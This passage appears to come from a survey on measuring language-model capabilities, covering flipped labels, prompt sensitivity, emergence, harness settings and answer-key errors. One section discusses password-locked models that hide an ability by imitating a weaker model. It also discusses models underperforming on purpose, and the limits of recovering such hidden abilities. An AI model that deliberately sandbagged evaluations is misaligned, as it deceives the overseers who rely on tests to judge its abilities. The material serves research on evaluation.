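*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation based on very simple networks. In the first of its two settings, a one-layer network predicts a number from examples of inputs and outputs. The inputs vary along many directions, some more important than others, and the network's size is the number of directions, $r$, that it can use. Shi and colleagues prove that the best network of size $r$ uses the $r$ most important directions.

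Now suppose that everything relevant to the task lies in those first $r$ directions, and compare a larger network of size $r'$. If the network saw long prompts in training, the larger one's extra squared error is approximately

$$\frac{r'-r}{M}\left(S+\sigma^2\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of examples in the prompt, $S$ is the strength of the true signal and $\sigma^2$ is the amount of random error in the labels. With 16 examples and four surplus directions, the larger network's error is higher by a quarter of $S+\sigma^2$. The surplus directions contribute nothing useful, but the network still reads something into them from a handful of noisy examples. If some of the relevant information lies outside the first $r$ directions, the larger network has an advantage that may outweigh this.

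The theory fits the finding that random labels hurt large models more, but it doesn't explain the flipped-label results. The simple network's prediction is proportional to the labels in the prompt, so reversing the sign of every label reverses the prediction, and even the smallest network would follow a complete flip. The theory leaves out prior beliefs. Its setup uses a new random rule for each prompt, so the network never learns a fixed meaning of "positive" that the examples would have to overcome. Shi and colleagues did find that larger Llama models were more affected by flipped labels, but their theorem doesn't explain why the smaller ones resisted.

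*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats each example as evidence that shifts the model's prior belief about which rule applies. On flipped labels for financial news, this account's predictions correlated at 0.96 with a model's actual behaviour. The model needed many more examples to adopt flipped labels than to adopt a persona, as one would expect if its prior belief about the labels was strong.

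The strength of that belief depends on training. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that task recognition and task learning compete during pre-training, and that more competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

### Changing the behaviour without changing the size

Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. It comes in the same sizes as PaLM, yet its accuracy did not fall below chance when the labels in its examples were flipped. It was better than PaLM at learning arbitrary labels such as foo and bar, by 9.6 points for the smallest model. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens both the ability to learn labels from examples and the reliance on the usual meanings of words, but strengthens the reliance more. This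 can't be true of every kind of post-training, since the InstructGPT model that followed flipped labels so readily had also been trained to follow instructions.

Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, then reversed the effect. They reasoned that ordinary instruction tuning lets a model ignore the examples, because the instruction and the labels already reveal the task. They fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on 22 datasets with the instructions removed and the labels replaced by arbitrary symbols, so that the model could work out the task only from the examples. None of this training used flipped labels.

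The flipped-label test of symbol tuning reversed the answer key as well as the example labels, so a high score here means the model followed the examples. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 points for the model with 8 billion parameters, 33.7 for the one with 62 billion and 34.0 for the one with 540 billion. The average still ended up no better than chance, and the smallest model got 6 to 7 points worse at tasks with ordinary labels. The training was short, with 1,000 steps taking 16 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model. It changed how each model treated its examples without adding a parameter.

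Recent small models also differ from the small models of 2022. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tested seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that wrong labels clearly hurt performance, which they say contradicts the 2022 findings. All seven also picked up flipped labels to some extent. They measured this as improvement over a prompt with no examples, which is easier to achieve than a score below chance. Still, something other than parameter count must explain the difference between the older and newer models at this size.

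### The claim that small models cannot flip

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for all eight models tested, which had 1 to 12 billion parameters, on all eight tasks. It argues that pre-training ties words like "positive" to their meanings too firmly for a few examples to change them.

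The rate had to be zero, because it counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the flipped label, and those two labels always differ. A model that reversed every answer would also score zero.

The study's accuracy figures are much more informative. The table shows them for film reviews with eight examples, and its last column uses the formula from the flipped-label test to estimate how often each model followed the reversed rule.

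| Model | Correct labels | Flipped labels | Implied share following the flip |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-1B, instruction-tuned | 84.2 | 66.9 | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 90.7 | 55.8 | 43% |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7 | 81.6 | 11% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 91.8 | 60.9 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0 | 52.1 | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 91.9 | 37.4 | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5 | 47.4 | 53% |
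| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1 | 63.0 | 35% |

The base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored well below chance, so at least one small model can follow flipped labels on this task. Size predicts little here, since the 12-billion-parameter Gemma followed the flipped labels less often than the 3-billion-parameter Llama, and the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B differ by 12 points despite having the same number of parameters.

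The prompts also told the models to classify each review by its sentiment, so a model that ignored the flipped examples was arguably following its instructions. Eight examples may be too few to show their full effect, since the base Llama's accuracy fell from 83.4% with two flipped examples to 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight, with no sign of levelling off.

Prompting with flipped examples still seems to work poorly on some tasks. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that it worked very badly on a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the start, while fine-tuning on flipped examples worked much better.

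### What this means for a test prompt

A tester who relied on the 2022 results could have treated the labels in a prompt as formatting and not checked them. With the largest InstructGPT model, getting every label wrong would have produced an elicitation gap of at least 67.8 points. The labels could all be wrong by accident, for instance if 1 means "harmful" in the examples and "harmless" in the answer key.

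A score of 22.5% on a two-way choice would look suspicious, because a model has to be able to tell the classes apart to get so many wrong. A partial effect is harder to spot. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 47.4% with flipped labels, which looks like the score of a model that can't do the task, but it scores 92.5% with correct labels. Anyone who used the 47.4% in an inability argument would be mistaking it for evidence of safety.

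A few wrong labels probably matter less. When three-quarters of the labels were correct, most of the models Wang, Tse and Zhu tested still improved as they saw more examples.

Bias in the choice of examples can be as harmful as wrong labels. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six open base models eight examples with the same label, then asked about items from the other class. Accuracy fell from between 51% and 86% with balanced examples to 12% or less in every model. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, had the biggest drop. It got 42% right when seven of the eight examples shared a label, and none right when all eight did. Software that picks the examples most similar to each question could easily produce such a prompt.

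The order of the examples also matters. Adding one example of the missing class raised accuracy from zero to 100% when Liu put it last, but had no effect when it came first. Chat formatting shrank the effect in one instruction-tuned model and reversed the usual pattern in another, so a result from a plain-text prompt may not hold for the same model used as a chatbot.

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so an evaluator has to check how a new model treats its examples. The easiest way is to run part of the test with correct labels, with shuffled labels and with no examples. If shuffling changes nothing, the examples are probably still just showing the model what format to use. Some recent models still behave this way. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) reports that shuffled labels made little difference when two audio models had to recognise emotions in speech, although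 the same models got noticeably worse at transcription.

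## How much the wording of a question matters, and whether scale cures it (from 2021)

Even if every label in a prompt is correct, the tester still has to choose the order of the examples, the wording of the question and the layout. These choices can change a score by more than the difference between two models, although they shouldn't affect the answers of a model that understands the task. Researchers disagree about whether larger models still have this problem.

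### Measuring sensitivity to the prompt

Suppose a tester gives two models the same questions, using four prompts that mean the same thing. These scores are invented:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average | Spread | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small model | 60 | 62 | 58 | 64 | 61 | 6 | 2.2 |
| Large model | 80 | 50 | 72 | 54 | 64 | 30 | 12.4 |

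The simplest measure is the spread, which is the best score minus the worst:

$$\text{spread}(m) = \max_i S(m,p_i) - \min_i S(m,p_i)$$

The spread depends only on the two most extreme prompts, and trying more prompts can never reduce it. The standard deviation uses all the prompts. The large model's scores are 16, 14, 8 and 10 points from their average of 64. The squares of those distances average 154, so the standard deviation is the square root of 154, or 12.4 points.

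The two models also change places. The large one wins on prompts 1 and 3, and the small one on prompts 2 and 4. Researchers often measure this with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every prompt ranks the models in the same order and 0 if the rankings cancel out. For $k$ prompts and $n$ models,

$$W = \frac{12\sum_{j}(R_j-\bar{R})^2}{k^2(n^3-n)}$$

where $R_j$ is the sum of model $j$'s ranks and $\bar{R}$ is the average of those sums. Here each model comes first twice and second twice, so both sums are 6 and $W$ is zero. Another option is to average the rank correlation over all pairs of prompts. Two of the six pairs agree (+1) and four disagree (−1), which gives −0.33.

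All these measures use total scores, which can stay the same while individual answers change. If a model gets only the first half of a test right with one prompt and only the second half right with another, the spread in scores is zero even though switching prompts changed the result on every question.

### Orders, layouts and synonyms

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, changed only the order of the examples in the prompt. Four examples can go in 24 orders. On film reviews, some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others left the same model close to guessing.

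On eight of 11 tasks, the standard deviation was lower for the GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters than for the one with 2.7 billion. On film reviews, for example, it fell from 10.7 points to 0.6. It rose on the other three tasks, including from 2.9 to 7.3 on telling subjective sentences from objective ones. But on all three, the smaller model did no better than always giving the most common answer. As in the flipped-label tests, a steady score doesn't show robustness when the model can't do the task.

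Good orders did not carry over from one model size to another. The rank correlation between the two GPT-3 models' scores across the 24 orders was 0.05. *Order Matters* (2025) still reports that orders that work well everywhere are hard to find.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the examples and their order fixed and varied the prompt's formatting, such as capitalization, spacing and punctuation. On one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. For LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats.

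The FormatSpread method searches for the best and worst prompt layouts without running every layout on every question. Over 320 layouts and 53 tasks, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5. We can't attribute that difference to the models, because the researchers scored LLaMA by the probability it gave each option and GPT-3.5 by the text it wrote.

Layout also affected which model scored higher. When either the 13- or the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 led by at least two points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points with a different layout. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 questions, so using more questions would not have revealed the problem.

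Improving a prompt's layout by small steps doesn't seem to work either. When Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in a row, accuracy kept moving in the same direction about a third of the time, as expected by chance.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with reworded instructions, using 6.5 million test instances in total. They tried around 200 rewordings for each of 25 tasks. On 15 of those 25, they found a pair of rewordings that produced largely opposite rankings of the models.

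In one of their examples, changing "excludes" to "lacks" in an instruction lowered accuracy by 28 points on average for Flan-T5-large, which has 780 million parameters. The same change raised accuracy by 46 points for the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 and made almost no difference for the 11-billion-parameter one.

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had to choose which of two words rhymed with a third. Its accuracy was 8% when the question contained a comma and 85% when a colon replaced the comma. Guessing would give about 50%, so weaker rhyming alone probably doesn't explain the 8%. The model may have answered in a form that the scoring program didn't accept, or misunderstood the question.

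Rewording a question sometimes changes its meaning. In an example from *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 could name the city where the Blue and White Niles meet, but got the answer wrong when asked for the "geographical location". The expected answer was still Khartoum, though a person might reasonably have answered the second question differently.

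### Larger models in the same family

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, concluded that scale does not make models more robust. They wrote ten rewordings of each user query with GPT-4's help and checked them by hand. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own. The scores below are the model's estimated percentage chances of winning that comparison, and the last column is the standard deviation divided by the average.

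| Model | Average | Worst wording | Best wording | Standard deviation | Relative to average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 19.5 | 5.4 | 43.5 | 13.3 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | 24.0 | 4.8 | 52.1 | 16.3 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-chat 70B | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 | 15.6 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2B | 15.3 | 4.4 | 36.6 | 11.8 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 7B | 31.0 | 8.7 | 62.4 | 19.1 | 0.61 |

Measured in points, the largest Llama's score varied slightly more with wording than the smallest's. But the smallest lost most of its comparisons whatever the wording, so its score had less room to vary. Relative to the average score, variation fell with size in both model families. Either measure might matter to someone choosing a model, and the study doesn't establish which is the better measure of robustness.

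Cao and colleagues calculated the 45-point gap for the 70-billion-parameter Llama by picking the best and worst wording separately for each query and then averaging the scores, so no single style of prompt scored 9.4 or 54.9. The gap also depends on the number of wordings, rising from 16 points with two to 45 with all 11. The larger gap is about three times the standard deviation, roughly what we would expect from 11 random draws from a bell curve.

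Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, reached the opposite conclusion from 50 open models. They looked at how combinations of words affect a model's confidence. For example, "green hand" can mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. They hide words from the model and calculate

$$I = v(\text{green, hand}) - v(\text{green}) - v(\text{hand}) + v(\text{neither})$$

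where $v$ is the log-odds the model gives to the correct answer when it sees only those words. They then change the layout slightly and measure how much each important effect changes, relative to its average size. The result runs from 0, for no change, to 2, when every effect reverses or vanishes.

Within each series of models, sensitivity fell as size increased, and instruction tuning and worked examples also reduced it. But even the steadiest model had a sensitivity score of 1.27, which is closer to 2 than to 0, and effects that involve many words stayed unstable in larger models. In the cases the researchers plotted, 60% to 80% of the important effects were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Models with higher sensitivity scores changed their answers more often, but a drop in the score is not the same as a smaller spread in accuracy.

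So the two studies don't contradict each other directly. They changed different parts of the prompt and measured different things. Comparisons that do use test scores give mixed results:

- On multiple-choice questions about images, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that the variation in accuracy fell from 7.1 to 2.6 points between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. In Gemma-3 it rose from 3.9 to 5.9 with size. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models also varied substantially.
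- *SyPS* (2026) measured how far social cues in a prompt sway a model. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive, but those with 7 to 14 billion differed widely.
- In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), answers to individual questions varied several times more in two small models than in two larger ones. The gap between the best and worst prompts narrowed with size in Llama but not in Qwen. The larger models also had a different kind of fine-tuning, so size may not explain all of this.

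Larger models are probably less sensitive, on average, to how a question is worded, at least on tasks that smaller models can also do. But there are too many exceptions for a tester to assume this of any particular large model.

### How much was the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that much of the reported sensitivity came from rigid scoring. On multiple-choice tests, scoring software often picks the option with the highest probability without letting the model write an answer. On open questions, it may search the text for a particular pattern. A different prompt can lead the model to express the same answer in another way, and the software then marks it wrong. (Hakim's brevity study may have had this problem.)

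They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and compared the usual scoring with a judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which saw the correct answer and decided whether the model's response meant the same thing. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, which is impossible with so small a deviation over 12 prompts and may be a misprint for 1.7.)

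Model rankings became more consistent as well. These are the average rank correlations between prompts, with the same models in both columns:

| Benchmark | Models | Usual scoring | Judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The usual MATH scorer, which recognises when two expressions are mathematically equal, was as stable as the judge, so automatic scoring isn't in itself the problem. On GPQA Diamond, though, the ranking of the four open models still changed a good deal between prompts when the judge scored the answers. The paper's higher figure of 0.90 for that benchmark includes three commercial models.

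This probably explains a large part of the early findings. Mizrahi and colleagues used exact matching on most of their tasks. Sclar and colleagues had already found that the scoring method mattered. A single small layout change moved accuracy by at least five points 24% of the time with text matching and 11% of the time with option probabilities.

The scoring method can't explain the 45-point gap in the Llama-2 results, because Cao and colleagues already used a model as judge. The difference between total scores and individual answers explains more. When people checked the answers in Hua and colleagues' study, they found that on 73% of the questions the answers to all 12 prompts were either all right or all wrong. On the other 27%, at least one prompt changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. That share was 48% on GPQA Diamond.

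A total can be steady despite this. Suppose that on 270 of 1,000 questions a model has an even chance of being right, independently for each prompt, and that its other answers never change. The standard deviation of its total score is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{270\times0.5\times0.5}}{1000} \approx 0.8\text{ percentage points}$$

A benchmark average would look very stable even though rewording any one of those 270 questions could change the answer. Sadrieh found that, on average, 54% of the variation within a question came from how particular prompts interacted with particular questions, so no fixed ranking of prompts could explain it.

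Rigid scoring can also make a model look more consistent than it is. When Sadrieh scored models by which listed option they assigned the highest probability, the differences between prompts shrank, and most of the training methods tested on the larger Qwen model became almost indistinguishable. A model can keep assigning the right option a slightly higher probability than the others and still write a different answer when it isn't given a list.

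### The judge's own errors

A judge model has its own prompt and makes its own mistakes. A judge that is too lenient would make every prompt look equally good. Hua and colleagues found that their judge's verdicts closely matched the majority verdicts of human markers, but they checked only 50 questions per benchmark and one model's answers to each.

They also tried a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, on ARC-Challenge, and the results hardly changed for most models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was both a judge and a model under test. Its standard deviation was 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini marked its answers and 2.0 when it marked them itself. The gap is small on scores around 95%, but the choice of judge mattered more here than the prompts did.

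Their study did not compare models of different sizes within a family, so it doesn't show whether larger models are less sensitive to wording. To find out, someone would have to run several sizes of one model with the same prompts and a good scorer, on tasks that even the smallest can do, and report changes in individual answers as well as in total scores.

### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

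A similar dispute concerns "emergent" abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes these as abilities that small models lack and that appear suddenly once size or compute crosses some threshold. Jason Wei and colleagues introduced the term in 2022, and *Emergence* (2025) counts 137 examples in their appendix. If abilities do appear without warning, tests on smaller models are poor evidence about what a larger one can't do.

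Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the suddenness comes from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose an answer has ten parts, the model gets each right with probability $p$, and the scorer gives credit only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the expected score is $p^{10}$:

| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---:|---:|
| 60% | 0.6% |
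| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first column could rise steadily with scale while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. A short test makes the jump look even sharper. At 60% per part, a model has about a 55% chance of getting nothing right in 100 questions, so a score of zero doesn't mean it has made no progress. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a smoothly changing score appears to jump because the scorer records only whether that score has passed a threshold.

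Some jumps in performance remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on two broad knowledge exams, MMLU and C-Eval, and measured the probability they gave to the correct answer, which can change smoothly. Performance still began to rise once the models' text-prediction error fell below a certain level. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), the scores of models trained from different random starting points formed separate clusters on an arithmetic task, even with a continuous measure.

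*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also objects to the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide whether a jump was emergent. In its example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The last step looks like a jump, but the emergence score is only 8.5, below the threshold for counting as emergent.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that some discontinuities might be real, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). By November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly concluded that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not all.

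Both kinds of score are useful for safety testing. If a dangerous task has ten steps and fails unless all ten succeed, the all-or-nothing score is the right measure of what the model can do today. The score for individual steps gives earlier warning. A model that improves from 60% to 80% per step gains only ten points on the full task, but a further rise to 95% would add almost 50. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method called PassUntil that uses small models to predict a larger model's chance of solving each problem, even when that chance is tiny.

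### Which score to report

For a claim about typical behaviour, testers should report the average score over many prompts and how widely the scores vary. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the average score for developers presenting a new model, and the score on the best prompt for people who will build a product around a single prompt.

A claim that a model can't do something also needs to be tested with the best prompt, because someone who wants to misuse the model can keep trying prompts until one works. The average score across prompts can be far lower than the best score. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B averaged 17% across all the rewordings of the prompt and scored 74% with the best one.

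The highest of many scores also partly reflects luck. If 100 prompts all have a true accuracy of 50% and the tester tries each on a different set of 100 questions, the best will score about 62% or 63% on average. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore recommend testing the chosen prompt again on fresh questions.

The tester should also say how many prompts they tried and whether the best score was still rising when they stopped. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the best score for the largest Llama-2 rose from 29 with one wording to 48 with five and 55 with 11, and the last wording added less than a point. That suggests ten more rewordings would add little, though worked examples or, for an agent, better tools could still raise the score a lot.

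The search for the worst wording has to start again for each new model, because the three Llama-2 models shared the same worst wording on only 2% of the queries. Asking the model which prompt it would do better with doesn't help much, since the 70-billion-parameter version chose correctly only 53% of the time.

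## Fine-tuning, tools and answer keys when models overtake their testers (from 2023)

Besides rewording the prompt, testers can fine-tune the model or give it tools and scaffolding, which often raises its score a lot. But fine-tuning usually requires good example answers, and every capability test requires a reliable way to mark the results. People have mostly supplied both, which gets harder once the model is better at the task than they are.

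### Converting a gain into training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a general knowledge test may be very different amounts of progress, so it is hard to compare methods that help on different tests. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the method. The calculation has four steps:

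1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute $C$, and measure its score.
2. Measure the score $p^*$ of a model trained with the same compute when it also has the help of the method.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that a model would need to reach $p^*$ without the method.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

Davidson and colleagues took scores from other people's papers rather than running their own experiments, and those scores often gave only a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, even though GPT-3's training used about 20 times as much compute. Matching Toolformer without tools would therefore take more than $20C$, so the gain is above 20. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the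 original training.

Most of the methods in the survey had gains above 5, but the gain depends heavily on the test. The training that produced InstructGPT had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. The Toolformer figure is also less precise than it looks, because Toolformer and GPT-3 come from different model families, and the relation between compute and performance varies by family.

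A gain measured at one model size may not hold at another. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute adds $\beta$ points to the plain score, and that the method adds $\Delta$ points. Then

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = 10^{\Delta/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 20 and the method adds 14 points, the gain is $10^{0.7}$, or about 5. For larger models that already do well on the test, a tenfold increase in compute might add only 7 points. If the method still adds 14 points, the gain is $10^2$, or 100. The gain is larger only because extra compute now adds fewer points. The number of points a method adds can also change with model size. Davidson and colleagues note that some methods work only on large enough models, and that chain-of-thought prompts typically helped bigger models more.

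The unit stops working when scores fall and then rise again as models grow. On Hindsight Neglect, the PaLM model with 8 billion parameters scored 20%, while the models with 1 billion and 62 billion parameters both scored about 45%. A method that raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score to 45% would be equivalent to either multiplying its compute by eight or cutting it to less than a hundredth.

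Davidson and colleagues calculated each gain at the model size used in the original paper and left open how the gain changes with compute. Anyone who uses these figures to set a safety margin for a much larger model is therefore assuming a relationship between gain and compute that nobody had measured.

### Recovering an ability that someone has hidden

Compute-equivalent gain measures how much a method improves a model's performance, but not how much of the model's ability it still misses. Measuring that gap requires knowing the model's true ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made this possible by deliberately hiding an ability in a model and then trying to recover it.

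Researchers trained a model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned the locked model without using the password and measured how much of the ability came back by comparing its new score with the score it got when given the password.

| Task | Locked model | Weak model it imitated | Source of good demonstrations |
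|---|---|---|---|
| Write a program | DeepSeek Coder, 7B | Pythia, 1B | GPT-4 |
| Solve a mathematics problem | DeepSeek Math, 7B | Pythia, 1B | GPT-4 |
| Explain what is wrong with some code | DeepSeek Coder, 7B | Pythia, 1B | Reference explanations |
| Answer multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral, 7B | Pythia, 7B | Official answers |

On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a whole program. The exception was explaining faulty code, where performance improved after a few demonstrations but never got close to the score with the password, however many the researchers added.

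Recovery also spread between subjects. Demonstrations from one part of a test usually unlocked the rest, even when each part had its own password. But demonstrations from a subject the researchers had never locked did not help much.

These results are encouraging, but most of the demonstrations came from GPT-4, a far stronger model than the ones being tested. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from the weaker Llama-7B, the locked models outperformed Llama-7B but often fell well short of their own hidden ability. More demonstrations didn't close the gap. The researchers therefore warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people demonstrating the task. They think the same problem weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

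A tester without good demonstrations can use reinforcement learning, which only requires the tester to recognise a good answer. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the best 64 attempts, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faulty code, provided that the locked model performed well enough before this training. It worked worse on mathematics, because the locked model, which imitated Pythia-1B, hardly ever produced a correct solution.

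The model's starting accuracy matters a lot because a weak model may produce no correct answers to reinforce. If the model gets 10% of its attempts right, a round of 640 contains about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the training batch. If it gets 0.1% right, the chance that a round contains no correct answers, and so leaves nothing to reinforce, is $0.999^{640}$, or about 53%.

Real elicitation may be harder than this. The researchers had trained their models to be good at these tasks before locking them, which may have left the ability easy to recover. In a comparison of models with 18 million parameters, those trained from scratch with the lock needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked after training. A model might also hide an ability by underperforming on purpose, and a password lock is only a simple imitation of that. The number of demonstrations is best read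 as a result about models with around 7 billion parameters learning from stronger teachers.

### The same model with a different memory

Testers sometimes miss an ability because their software limits what the model can do. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of puzzle games without instructions. The model sees a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a list of legal moves at each step, and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the model's number of moves with a human baseline, and 100% means matching or beating that baseline on every level.

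The foundation ran all models through the same simple software, or harness, so that comparisons would be fair. The best score at launch was 0.51%, and by July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives two reasons for the low score. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the game's record when it grew beyond 175,000 characters.

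OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, so the model kept its reasoning and the record was summarised instead of cut when it got too long. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3% while producing a sixth as much output. The original design was meant to treat all models equally, but deleting private reasoning only affects models that reason privately, so the design became a handicap for models trained to build on their earlier thoughts.

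François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet objects to harnesses built for the benchmark, but not to general settings that any customer can use. Different settings for different companies' models do make comparisons less equal, which Chollet considers acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. (The comparison in the headline is doubtful for another reason. Opus 5's 30.2% was reportedly four times the previous record, which suggests it comes from the non-public games, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored lower than on the public ones.)

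ARC Prize then began to report scores for both setups. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives both for OpenAI's next model. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long records.

| Thinking effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---:|---:|
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
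| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The setup affects both the score and what a tester would conclude about extra thinking. A tester with only the standard results would conclude that it improves performance a great deal, but the adapted results show no benefit because the model had almost nothing left to gain. The adapted run at maximum effort also cost less, about $17,000 compared with $26,000.

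By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The setup still changed the score by almost 30 points, about four times the new model's improvement over GPT-6 Astra's best standard score.

A harness built specially for the games can do even more for an older model. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, up from 13.3%. When a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. This helped, but it can't explain most of the increase.

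It's unclear how much of that 95% reflects the model's own ability rather than the harness. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, but not if the prompt effectively supplies it. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator, but not include a French–English dictionary. A harness that tells the model to work like a physicist falls somewhere in between. The distinction matters less for a safety case, because people who want to misuse a model can build harnesses too.

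### When the answer key is wrong

Better elicitation produces more correct answers, but they raise the score only if the marker recognises them as correct. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web access and programming tools, solved 49 of them for less than $3 each on average.

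Astra's score was lower after the first round of marking. The team and the experts then rechecked several answers marked wrong and found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. In each case, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. The one problem it failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved it either.

An answer key doesn't have to change to become a worse measure. Suppose a share $e$ of its answers are wrong, and a model gets a share $q$ of the questions right. If its answers never happen to match a wrong key, and the errors in the key are unrelated to which questions it can solve, then

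$$\text{measured score} = q(1-e)$$

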